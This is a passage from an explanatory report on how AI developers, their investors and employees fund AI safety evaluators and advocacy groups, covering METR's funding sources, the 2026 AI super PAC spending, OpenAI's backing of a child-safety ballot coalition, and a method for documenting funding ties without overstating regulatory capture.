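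METR does not publish how much it has received through the fund. Manifund expected the fund to give $64 million to AI safety in 2026. If, for example, a tenth of that went to METR, METR would receive $6.4 million, or about 9% of its recent commitments. Including the RAND money, sources linked to Anthropic investors would then have supplied about 23% of those commitments. The actual share could be lower or much higher, because the fund may have recommended less or more and METR's other donors may also own Anthropic shares.

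### Family and career ties

Critics of METR often mention Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. The Blaze describes him as a current Anthropic employee. Karnofsky has acknowledged a significant conflict of interest, including a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. He also wrote that a new role he took before joining Anthropic would give him no authority over grants.

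This marriage would matter a great deal if Karnofsky had approved a grant to METR or advised on one. Neither The Blaze nor Protos identifies such a decision. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* covers disclosure and conflicts in investigating and recommending grants, but it can't show who stepped aside from a particular grant. Coefficient could settle the question by publishing who worked on the RAND grant and what conflicts they declared.

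Paul Christiano worked with Dario Amodei at OpenAI, shared a house with him and later led the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. The Blaze takes these details from the New York Post and concludes that METR is "not as independent as advertised". These details make it likely that METR's founders and Anthropic's knew each other and shared some views about AI. But The Blaze does not connect Christiano to METR's work on Anthropic after METR left the centre, which a critic would have to do to show that these ties affected an assessment.

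### How well each link holds up

| Link | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna's philanthropy holds Anthropic shares | Shown | Moskovitz confirmed it |
| The shares are worth more than $7.7 billion | Inferred | The figure assumes the largest stake that Forbes thought possible |
| Good Ventures holds the shares | Inferred | Moskovitz said "our foundation", but the tax filing does not name Anthropic |
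| Coefficient's money has reached METR | Shown, indirectly | It funds the RAND programme that gave METR $10 million |
| Tallinn's fund has supported METR | Shown | METR lists the fund's recommendations |
| METR would collapse without Anthropic-linked donors | Inferred | The traceable share is small, but METR does not publish every amount |
| Family or career ties changed a grant or a finding | Inferred | Critics have shown relationships but no decision that depended on them |
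| Anthropic pays METR's staff | Contradicted | METR takes no company money, although it accepts free tokens |

Bass was right that money from Anthropic's investors reaches METR, but wrong to treat an investor's gift as a payment from the company. Anthropic does not choose how Moskovitz and Tuna spend their money, and it cannot cancel a RAND grant because it dislikes a report.

### What a share listing would change

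The money that METR has received from Anthropic's investors is small compared with what Anthropic's founders and employees may soon give away. In January 2026, all seven co-founders pledged to donate 80% of their wealth but named no recipients. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates from reported ownership stakes that the pledge could be worth $37.8 billion. Some employees have also promised shares to charity. One person who pledged half of their Anthropic equity has acknowledged that donations that depend on the company's success are still a source of bias.

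A stock-market listing would make it much easier to turn these promises into cash. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic has filed the necessary papers with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and in early November it planned to list later that month. One estimate predicts that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. If they did, and donors spent 10% a year, they would give away $37 billion annually. A 1% share of that would bring AI safety another $370 million a year, about two-thirds of what Manifund counted for the whole field in 2025.

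thezvi also mentions Anthropic's own recent contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. At May's valuation, 5% of the company would be worth about $48 billion. If that fund ever paid an evaluator, the tie would be closer than Bass's because the money would have come from the company itself. The most important fact about the fund would then be who chooses its grants and whether Anthropic can replace them.

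Coefficient is likely to handle some of the employees' money. When Semafor asked about the impression that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger rejected the label and said he had almost no idea how much money would come, because the donors were individuals making their own choices. Their independence offers some protection, since a hundred donors are less likely to all withdraw funding over a report than a single donor is. But if they all hold the same shares, a fall in the share price could make them all poorer at once.

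Suppose donors gave $4 billion a year to AI safety, and half of it came from people whose wealth was entirely in Anthropic shares. If the share price halved and these people cut their giving in proportion, the field would lose $1 billion, or 25% of its annual funding. If they had already sold three-quarters of their shares and put the money in unrelated investments, it would lose only $250 million, or about 6%. A stock market listing could therefore reduce the field's dependence on Anthropic if donors sell early, though insiders usually have to wait several months after a listing to sell.

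*ea as a moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that relying on wealth from Anthropic would weaken safety groups' ability to say that Anthropic should be constrained, even if the company behaves well. Without being threatened, a director who expects to ask Anthropic's former employees for money next year may hire fewer people who want the company to stop training new models. Over several years, such choices could make the field friendlier to Anthropic without anyone changing a finding.

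This danger is real, but refusing all such money would make it harder for evaluators to fund their work. They compete with AI companies for staff, and governments have so far paid for little of the work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators needed "a viable business model". A foundation that sold its Anthropic shares and then promised an evaluator five years of funding would create a much weaker conflict of interest than one that kept its shares and renewed the grant every year.

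METR now refuses all gifts from developers' employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR would consider such gifts if the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. But the current rule's wording would still allow an Anthropic engineer to resign after the listing and donate the next day. It would also allow an engineer who stays to give to Coefficient without naming a recipient, and Coefficient could then choose METR.

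## Money for advocacy and the laws it seeks

Donors to a campaign group usually know what it will argue and give for that reason, whereas someone who pays for an evaluation shouldn't know the result in advance. Bias ruins an evaluation but is normal in advocacy, so readers learn very little from evidence that a campaign group agrees with its donors. They need to know whose views the group is presenting and what rule would result if it succeeded.

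Much of the industry's advocacy money in 2026 went into the US midterm elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits linked to the industry. Among these donors, Anthropic funded a campaign for stricter rules, while OpenAI's president and two venture capitalists funded one for lighter rules.

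### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a super PAC that began in August 2025, took in $50.3 million by the end of that year, according to its *FEC Form 3X* (2026). In the next quarter it received a single gift of $25 million. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists the donor as a16z Capital Management, part of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and attributes half the gift to each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The firm has invested in OpenAI.

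Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of political spending, puts the total raised by the super PAC and its affiliated committees at $80.8 million as of late November 2026. Andreessen and Horowitz account for $50 million of that. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in September 2025. Together, the four supplied about 93% of the money.

The Brockmans gave to Leading the Future as individuals, so it is inaccurate to say that OpenAI funds it. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million, but many OpenAI employees objected after the network helped defeat a candidate who had written an AI safety law. Brockman told staff he no longer planned to give the money and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

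The network's structure makes its donors harder to notice. In the first quarter of 2026, Leading the Future reported no advertising for or against candidates but gave $10 million to other political committees. Its affiliate Think Big supports Democrats, and its affiliate American Mission supports Republicans. A voter who saw a Think Big advertisement would have to look up Think Big's donors, find Leading the Future among them, and then look up Leading the Future's donors to find Andreessen's name.

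### Public First

Two former members of Congress launched Public First Action in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. As a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, the group does not have to name its donors. It also has affiliated super PACs. Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to the group in February 2026, and a second gift in July brought the company's total to $40 million.

Anthropic's staff have also given their own money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First network. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports another $2.15 million from several employees in one quarter. In April, Anthropic also set up a conventional political action committee, which can give directly to candidates. However, its money comes from employees, who may each give at most $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg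 Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. That share is probably too high. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) gives the $80 million as the total at the end of June. Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, according to a person familiar with the matter. If so, Anthropic's second $20 million, given in July, brought the total to at least $100 million and Anthropic's share to no more than 40%.

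Anthropic barred Public First Action from using either of its gifts, which total $40 million, to influence an election. The group could still spend other donors' money on campaigns and Anthropic's on public education. It says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms. If it had raised about $100 million, it would have had about $60 million not covered by Anthropic's restriction, plus any later donations. The published figures are therefore consistent with the group keeping its promise, though only its accounts could prove that it did.

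### Announced totals and federal filings

Both networks have announced much larger sums than their super PACs' filings show.

| Network | Measure | Announced or reported in the press | Federal filings, as counted by Citation Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Raised | More than $140 million | $80.8 million |
| Leading the Future | Spent | At least $54 million | $37.3 million |
| Public First | Raised | More than $80 million by June | $12.9 million |
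| Public First | Spent | More than $63 million | $23.3 million |

The $140 million that Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported for Leading the Future in April includes its affiliated groups. One of them, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. The total may also include pledges. If it includes Brockman's second $25 million, about $34 million remains unexplained. Some of the gap in spending comes from state elections, which the federal count excludes. For example, the network spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

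The gap is wider for Public First. Citation Needed's tracker shows Public First's super PACs spending more than they raised, so it must be missing some of their income, perhaps transfers from the parent nonprofit. Public First, which campaigns for transparency from AI companies, therefore reveals less about its donors than its opponent does. Anthropic chose to disclose its gifts, but most of the other large donors have not.

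Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's investigation for The Intercept, reports that the Leading the Future network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. The network did not respond to The Intercept.

### What the spending achieved

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the New York state legislator who wrote the state's AI law. Of the $50.7 million the two networks spent in all the primaries, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing him in a Democratic primary for Congress, according to Sledge. Bores lost in June, even though Public First spent considerably more to help him than Leading the Future spent to stop him.

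Leading the Future had a higher win rate overall than Public First. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, with two races still uncalled, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But win rates mostly depend on which races a group enters, and Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

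Winning candidates may not do what their backers want. Donalds supported state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails". A donation can still help a lobbyist get a meeting, but these examples suggest that it is hard to infer a politician's vote from campaign donations.

### What each side wants in law

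Leading the Future wants a single national framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told the Los Angeles Times that such a framework would create jobs and help the United States compete with China (*Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026). Voters might not have learned of this aim from the group's advertisements, because it planned to discuss subjects such as immigration and the economy in them, sometimes without mentioning AI.

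Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. In February it also asked for transparency from companies that build the most powerful models, limits on AI chip exports, and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. By July it was also calling for independent evaluation of models that could cause a catastrophe, civil penalties for unsafe practices, and a government power to slow or block dangerous releases (Anthropic, 2026).

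Parts of this list would cost Anthropic money, since the government could block Anthropic's models. Other parts could help its business, such as the proposal to curb "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of another model. Anthropic argues that this would keep authoritarian governments from using American technology, but it would also protect the company's product from low-cost copies. A policy can serve both purposes, so it makes sense to judge each proposal separately.

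### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

Anthropic announced how much it gave Public First Action, what the money was for and what the group could not spend it on. OpenAI was less forthcoming with some of the people it wanted as allies in California.

In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) and OpenAI announced their support for the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The act, which combined two competing ballot initiatives, would require AI companies to identify young users and protect them from emotional manipulation and targeted advertising. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition then sought endorsements from child safety organisations. Futurism's *Open Secrets* calls the coalition a front group founded by lawyers working for OpenAI, and reports that organisers at several of the organisations told the San Francisco Standard they were blindsided to learn of OpenAI's role. Gizmodo's *Group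 Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* quotes one nonprofit leader as having "a very grimy feeling" about it.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI pledged $10 million to advance the act. The coalition's outreach and public materials reportedly did not mention that OpenAI was its main funder.

OpenAI's tie to the coalition appeared in state records, which complicates calling it "secret". OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a California campaign filing dated 8 January, shows that the coalition's registered name includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI", so anyone who found the filing could have learned of the tie. OpenAI had also put its name to the January announcement. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs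 officer, pointed to the appeal of the partnership when asked what OpenAI stood to gain.

But disclosure has to reach people in time for them to use it. The director of a small charity who receives an email about protecting children is unlikely to search a state database before replying. Even press coverage could give the wrong impression. An NBC Bay Area report, summarised in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, described OpenAI as joining forces with the coalition, as if the coalition had existed without it.

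Like the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath, the endorsers didn't know who was paying. If the first email had named OpenAI, some would have refused to endorse the proposal, and others might have asked for changes to the text first. Lawmakers and voters were also misled if they took a long list of child safety groups as evidence that those groups had independently decided to support the company's proposal. Critics still had to argue from the proposal's text that it was bad for children, because the concealment doesn't show that.

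### David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups, an accusation of capture in Stigler's sense.

Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53, a California transparency law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. When Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action, it repeated that it did not want to hold back smaller developers and that its proposals would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation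 Group* (2026) reports that critics still accused the company of using regulation to hinder competition.

The revenue threshold is good evidence against the claim that SB 53 was meant to crush start-ups. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the law was meant to disadvantage Anthropic's larger rivals. If Anthropic already does most of what a law requires and a competitor of similar size does not, complying will cost the competitor more. But that difference could also exist because Anthropic adopted sensible practices early, and a law that spreads them is good for the public.

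The strongest evidence for Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is that Anthropic openly lobbies for AI laws and spends millions on advocacy. The evidence that those laws work against the public interest is much weaker. In a Pew survey cited by the Los Angeles Times, 58% of Americans worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. A poll about regulation in general can't justify every clause of SB 53, but to support his charge, Sacks would have to identify the clauses that hurt the public and show that Anthropic helped put them there.

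The same test applies to Leading the Future, whose opponents could accuse it of corrosive capture. Its filings and public statements are good evidence of what it intended and did. A shift in policy is harder to show, because a network that wants to stop new rules may succeed without changing the text of any law. Hunt noted after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a donor who wins over enough senators can block a bill that most of their colleagues support. A critic would need to find something like a bill that had the votes and lost them when senators abandoned it after the network spent money on their races. The critic would also have to show that the public lost something, and Leading the Future could reply that 50 sets of state rules would have cost more than they were worth.

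### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI suspected that wealthy competitors were funding some of its critics. In 2025 it sent subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for evidence, to several small groups that opposed its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company, including Encode, which works on AI policy, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI).

Nathan Calvin of Encode said OpenAI seemed unable to believe that Encode's members "actually care about this", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, answered that the advocacy groups kept avoiding saying who funded them. She wanted to know whether their backers owned shares in OpenAI's competitors.

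The question was fair, because the public would have wanted to know if Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer and was suing OpenAI, had secretly paid for a campaign against its restructuring. But a subpoena is expensive to answer, especially for a group with few staff and no lawyers of its own, and a large company can use one to discourage criticism even when it also has a legitimate reason to send it. A narrower request, such as one for a list of donors who gave more than $10,000, would burden a small group far less than a request for its private messages about a bill.

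OpenAI's search also produced a false lead. The chair of CANI lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, which led OpenAI to suspect a connection to Musk. According to The Decoder, the owners, an elderly couple, told the San Francisco Standard that they had named the company after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

A few months later, the California filing for the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition listed O'Leary as OpenAI's contact. By the standard she had applied to Encode, the charities the coalition approached were entitled to know who was paying for it.

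### Testing the child safety proposal for capture

The Parents & Kids Safe AI Act is a useful test of a capture claim because OpenAI's funding and the policy it supported are both fairly well documented. In March 2026, the privacy group EPIC joined a coalition that urged OpenAI to withdraw the initiative (EPIC, 2026). The coalition argued that the initiative's protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue, and that it let a company write the rules it would have to follow. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations they linked to ChatGPT.

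| What a critic has to show | Evidence in this case | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An account of the public interest that others can contest | EPIC wants broader protections and a right to sue, while Common Sense Media called the act the strongest of its kind in the country | An estimate of how many children each version would protect, and how well |
| A shift toward the industry | The act combined two rival initiatives, and an earlier bill offers another comparison | Proof that the final rule was weaker than it would have been without OpenAI |
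| Intent and action by the company | OpenAI publicly backed the act and reportedly pledged $10 million | Evidence of why it wanted particular clauses |

The second row matters most. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in October 2025. If the bill let families sue and the act took away that right, comparing the two would support the critics. The act may be a large retreat from the bill, but the bill never became law. Compared with existing law, the act may give children several new protections and take some legal rights away from families.

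Common Sense Media may have reasoned that a weaker measure with OpenAI's support was better than a stronger one that OpenAI would spend millions to defeat. That would mean OpenAI influenced the text. Any capture would be weak rather than strong if the public was still better off with the act than without it. Carpenter and Moss also require a repeated pattern, which one proposal is not enough to establish.

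Common Sense Media has its own conflict of interest. It wrote the act with OpenAI's backing in January, and by May its Youth AI Safety Institute was accepting money from the OpenAI Foundation. Its praise for the act should therefore carry less weight than praise from a child safety group without financial ties to OpenAI, though the timing doesn't show that the grant was a reward.

### Laws that rely on private auditors

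The act would also require annual independent safety audits, which the state's attorney general would enforce. Amodei has called for mandatory testing by outside auditors. Laws like these would give private auditors part of a regulator's job, so companies' influence over those auditors could become regulatory capture in the strict sense.

The 2025 draft of California's SB 813 let the attorney general designate private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, the developer could use the certificate as a defence in court. If a certificate cost $1 million and protected a developer from $100 million in damages, the developer would have much more reason to pressure the certifier than to pressure an evaluator whose report has no legal force.

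To address this risk, the bill required the attorney general to consider whether an applicant was independent of the AI industry. The attorney general could also revoke an applicant's designation if it later lost that independence. The 2025 draft of another Californian bill, AB 1405, covered auditors more generally, requiring them to enrol with a state agency and giving the public a way to report misconduct.

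OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the two bills in 2026. Their agreement makes it less likely that either company was using a bill to hurt the other, but both might benefit from the same lenient auditor. Their support is also weak evidence of capture, because a company may support a bill after lawmakers have changed it in the company's favour, or because it has accepted a rule it could not stop. The order of events can help separate these explanations. If a company opposed a bill, proposed an amendment and announced its support on the day lawmakers adopted the amendment, any shift in the company's favour is probably in that amendment.

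Some clauses matter more than others to an auditor's independence. They are the ones to compare between the early and final texts of SB 813, AB 1405 and Illinois's SB 315:

| Clause | Change that would favour developers | Change that would protect independence |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The developer chooses and can switch every year | A public agency assigns one |
| Who pays | The developer negotiates the fee | Developers pay a fixed fee into a common pool |
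| Legal effect of a pass | Protection from lawsuits | No protection, or protection that ends if the developer withheld information |
| Other business and jobs | The auditor may sell the developer other services or negotiate a job there | A ban on other services, and a wait before changing employer |
| Who checks the auditor | Nobody outside the audit firm | An agency repeats some of the tests |

A change in the left-hand direction would not by itself show capture. Lawmakers might let developers choose their auditors because only a handful of firms can do the work and an agency might assign a firm that lacks the skill. A liability defence might help the public if it led many more developers to agree to careful audits. Critics would have to show that the harms outweighed these benefits and that industry pressure helped cause the change.

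If a law came into force with weak protections, companies could capture the auditors. For example, developers might be able to choose among three certifiers that use the same legal standard, two of which pass 80% of models while the third passes 95%. Developers would start moving to the third, and the other two would relax their tests to keep their clients. After a few years, all three would pass models that the law was supposed to stop, even though its text had not changed.

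To prove capture, a critic would also need evidence that developers sought this leniency, such as messages in which they threatened to switch certifiers. Those messages would be hard to obtain, but a regulator could at least compare the certifiers' pass rates and retest some models. In Gujarat, repeat measurements exposed false reports without anyone having to prove what the auditors or factories intended.

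## How to document a funding tie without claiming capture

Journalists and researchers cannot demand a company's private messages or retest its models, so most of what they write about AI funding has to come from public records. These records can often show that a payment was made, but rarely what effect it had.

### Where to look

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's tax return (Form 990) | Total contributions and fees for a year | Most donors' names, and free services |
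| A nonprofit donor's tax return (Schedule I of Form 990) | Each US organisation that received more than $5,000, with the amount and purpose | Foreign recipients, and most payments to contractors |
| A funder's grant database | Grants by date and amount | Grants the funder has not posted, such as Coefficient Giving's $160 million to Resolution |
| The recipient's donor page | Donors, sometimes with amounts and dates | Gifts below a threshold the recipient chooses |
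| Acknowledgements in a paper | Who paid for or helped with that paper | Usually the amounts, and who funds the authors' employers |
| A system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a model | Which outsiders tested the model | Usually the fee and the terms |
| Federal Election Commission filings | Donors to super PACs, and spending on federal races | The original source of money that came through a nonprofit |
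| US lobbying reports | The client, the bills it lobbied on and its approximate spending | What it asked lawmakers to do |
| The EU Transparency Register | An organisation's own estimate of its lobbying costs, and the EU laws it follows | Exact spending, and what it asked officials to do |

It helps to check both the funder's and the recipient's tax returns. An evaluator may black out a foundation's name on the public copy of its return, but the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024) require a nonprofit that makes grants to name the US organisations it supports. The OpenAI Foundation's return, for example, should eventually list the American recipients of its AI resilience grants. The Frontier Model Forum's returns should also show the size of some AI Safety Fund grants, if the Forum now pays them from its own accounts.

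This only works when the payer is a nonprofit. Anthropic and Google are companies, which don't file public tax returns that list their gifts. A donation directly from a developer to an evaluator could be missing from both sides' public records.

METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and its tax return for 2024 is consistent with that. According to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, METR took in $13.6 million that year, 99.7% of it from contributions, and reported no income from services. But the return doesn't prove the claim, because the public can't see who made the contributions.

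The return probably would not show METR's free tokens either. Under the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, nonprofits count in-kind gifts of property as contributions, but not gifts of services. The IRS's draft *2008 Form 990 Core (Parts VIII through XI) Instructions* (2008) also excludes the free use of equipment. One of these exclusions probably covers free use of a model, so METR could fill in the form correctly without reporting the tokens.

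Tax returns are also slow to appear. In August 2026, the latest METR return on ProPublica's site was for 2024. The $71 million in commitments that METR announced that month may not appear there until late 2027 or later.

A company named as a contributor in a filing may have only passed on donations from its staff. According to the IRS, the recipient may list the employer as the contributor when employees give through payroll. The only clue may be a ticked box marked "Payroll".

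Intermediaries can also hide the original donor. METR's *Why donate?* recommends that most donors use every.org, a platform that passes their gifts on in unrestricted batches. Other donors give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The charity is then the legal donor, so a tax return usually shows the charity's name. Epoch AI handles this well by listing $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn in January 2025 on its donor page and noting that it came through such a fund.

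Donor pages are voluntary, so each organisation decides what to include. Epoch AI names only donors who gave $70,000 or more, while CSET's threshold is $2,500. METR names many donors but gives no amounts. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding among the subjects on which it may restrict information, so a name missing from its donor page is only weak evidence that the person or company gave nothing.

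### Medical registers and think-tank trackers

A 2010 US law requires makers of drugs and medical devices, rather than the doctors and teaching hospitals they pay, to report the payments. The government publishes them in a database called Open Payments. The reports cover meals, travel and shares as well as cash, and doctors can dispute an entry before it becomes public.

A similar register for AI would solve much of the problem with free tokens, because Anthropic knows what it would have charged METR for them. It would also help researchers look for a funding effect. Medical researchers have matched Open Payments with doctors' prescribing records, which would have been much harder if every doctor had kept a list in a different format.

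Think tanks have no such register in the United States, but outside groups partly make up for its absence. Transparify rated think tanks from zero to five stars on how openly they disclosed their donors, and gave its top rating to those that published amounts and linked them to particular projects. By those criteria, Epoch AI's page would probably score highest, followed by CSET's, which sorts donors into broad tiers, and then METR's. The Quincy Institute's Think Tank Funding Tracker lists gifts from governments and defence contractors to many think tanks, so a reader can look up a donor and see which of those think tanks it funds.

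These ratings measure only openness. A think tank funded entirely by one chip maker could still earn five stars by publishing every payment.

### What to record for each tie

A useful record of a tie has nine entries. This is one for the money that METR received through the Audacious Project, which METR announced in METR's post of October 2024:

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Payer | Donors brought together by the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED |
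| Recipient | METR |
| Amount | About $17 million, out of about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND |
| Period | Not published, but it cannot all have counted as income in 2024 |
| Purpose | Developing and using tests that monitor AI systems for dangerous abilities |
| Conditions | Not published |
| Share of income | Unknown, because METR's public figures do not divide its income by donor |
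| Date of disclosure | 9 October 2024 |
| Recipient's reply | METR says independent funding has been crucial to its choice of research |

The entry for the period comes from comparing two records. METR received $13.6 million in contributions from all donors in 2024, so at least $3.4 million of the $17 million must belong to another year. The gaps are worth keeping in the record so that readers can see what nobody has established and reporters know what to ask.

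Mistaking the period a grant covers can make a recipient look far more dependent on a funder than it is. A nonprofit funder that uses accrual accounting records a grant when it promises the money, so it reports nearly the full value of a three-year grant in the first year. If it promises $900,000 over three years to an evaluator that spends $1 million a year, it is paying for 30% of each year's work, but its tax return would seem to show it paying for almost all of one year's.

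The documented funding conditions should include who can end the payments, who may read a draft and whether the fee depends on the result. Apollo Research, for example, publishes a ban on result-dependent fees, so a reporter can ask whether a contract follows it. The date of each policy should also be recorded, because policies change. METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees replaced a looser rule, so the same gift could have been acceptable in one year and forbidden in another.

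The date of disclosure matters most in relation to when people relied on the work, as the dispute over FrontierMath showed.

The recipient's reply can change the finding, so it is best to ask for it before publication. A $500,000 grant from a developer to a group with an annual budget of $1 million looks like half the group's income. The group might reply that the grant covers five years, which would reduce the developer's share to 10%. If the group refuses to answer, the record should include that as well.

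### Five levels of claim

Sorting claims into five levels keeps evidence of a payment apart from evidence of its effects.

| Level | Claim | Evidence needed | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tie exists | A contract, a filing or a statement from either side | "Google.org has given CSET at least $1 million." |
| 2 | The recipient depends on it | The payer's share of income, or proof that the recipient needs its permission or its products | "Coefficient Giving supplied about 96% of the donations Epoch AI itemises, so Epoch AI would struggle to replace it." |
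| 3 | The recipient's conduct changed | Altered drafts, or a comparison with similar work done without the tie | "The same audit firms were more lenient under the system in which factories chose and paid them." |
| 4 | A public rule changed | Successive drafts, and documents that connect the change to the payer or the work it funded | "The agency exempted small models after the company asked it to, and used the company's wording." |
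| 5 | The rule was captured | Repeated shifts towards the industry and away from a stated public interest, which the industry sought and helped cause | "The company has repeatedly persuaded the agency to weaken its testing rules, and the public is less safe as a result." |

The sentence at level 3 describes the pollution auditors in Gujarat, and the sentences at levels 4 and 5 are invented.

A critic does not always have to prove every level in order, because a company can lobby for a rule change without involving an evaluator.

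Levels 1 and 2 are often enough to say that a conflict of interest exists, but words like "biased" and "softened" need evidence at level 3. Journalists often use vague phrases that fall between these, and those cause more trouble. "Industry-backed", for example, could describe a group that gets 1% of its money from companies or one that gets 90%. The phrase is true of CSET, which has taken money from AI companies, but readers wouldn't learn from it that a single philanthropy provided most of CSET's money. Giving the amount or the share avoids this problem and takes only a few more words.

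### Two claims rewritten

Bass (2026) wrote of METR that "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll." This is a level 1 claim, and it is wrong, because METR takes no pay from Anthropic. The records support a different one:

> METR takes no money from Anthropic but uses its models for free. METR has also received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving. The philanthropy of Coefficient Giving's main donors holds Anthropic shares.

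The Argentine news article *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, published by El Destape, describes METR's ties to Anthropic in about the right terms. It reports that METR receives no direct funding from Anthropic but shares part of its professional world and uses its models. This is less dramatic than a claim of capture, but it gives readers two real ties to consider.

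Bass also wrote that Anthropic "has built a regulatory capture machine that cannot be turned off." That is a level 5 claim, but later in the same post he describes capture as a possibility and calls it "eventual". By his own account, then, it has not happened yet. His best evidence concerns the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and it reaches level 2:

> Coefficient Giving supplied most of the Tarbell Center's funding as of 2025, and the philanthropy of Coefficient's main donors holds Anthropic shares. Tarbell says donors do not control its reporting.

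A journalist could compare Tarbell-supported articles about Anthropic with articles on the same events by reporters Tarbell does not support. A consistent difference might be evidence at level 3, although Tarbell may attract reporters who already worry about AI.

### Errors with amounts

Protos headed a section of its article on Bass's claims "METR annualized funding commitments of $142M". It got that figure by doubling the $71 million in commitments METR received over six months, which assumes that donors will keep promising money at the same rate. The figure is about 17 times what METR spent in 2024, though readers could mistake it for a yearly budget.

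It is safer to report the original figure and the period it covers. "Commitments" is also more accurate than El Destape's word, "raised", which could suggest that METR already had the money.

Errors can grow as one outlet repeats another. World Journal's *稱找第三方評鑑風險 X用戶：Anthropic自導自演AI末日論*, a Chinese-language article about Bass's post, gives the value of Moskovitz's Anthropic shares as $770 million, but Bass had written $7.7 billion. The mistake turns a fifteenfold rise from $500 million into a rise of about 50%. It probably came from converting billions into the Chinese unit 億, which is 100 million.

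The date of the starting value is uncertain too. Bass dates the $500 million value to early 2025, but Protos dates Forbes's estimate to November of that year. A careful writer would check the Forbes estimate before describing how fast the stake grew.

Another common mistake is to credit one recipient with a total that several share. A headline could easily call the Audacious Project's $38 million for Canary "METR's $38 million grant," although METR's share was less than half of that. A larger version of the same mistake is to present total AI safety funding, which also covers basic research and training, as money for the evaluators of one company.

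### Errors about who decided

CSET's donor page lists a gift from the "Frontier Model Forum AI Safety Fund". The gift first appeared in CSET's report for 2024, when the Meridian Institute still ran the fund, so the AI companies' trade association may not have chosen to fund CSET, despite the fund's name.

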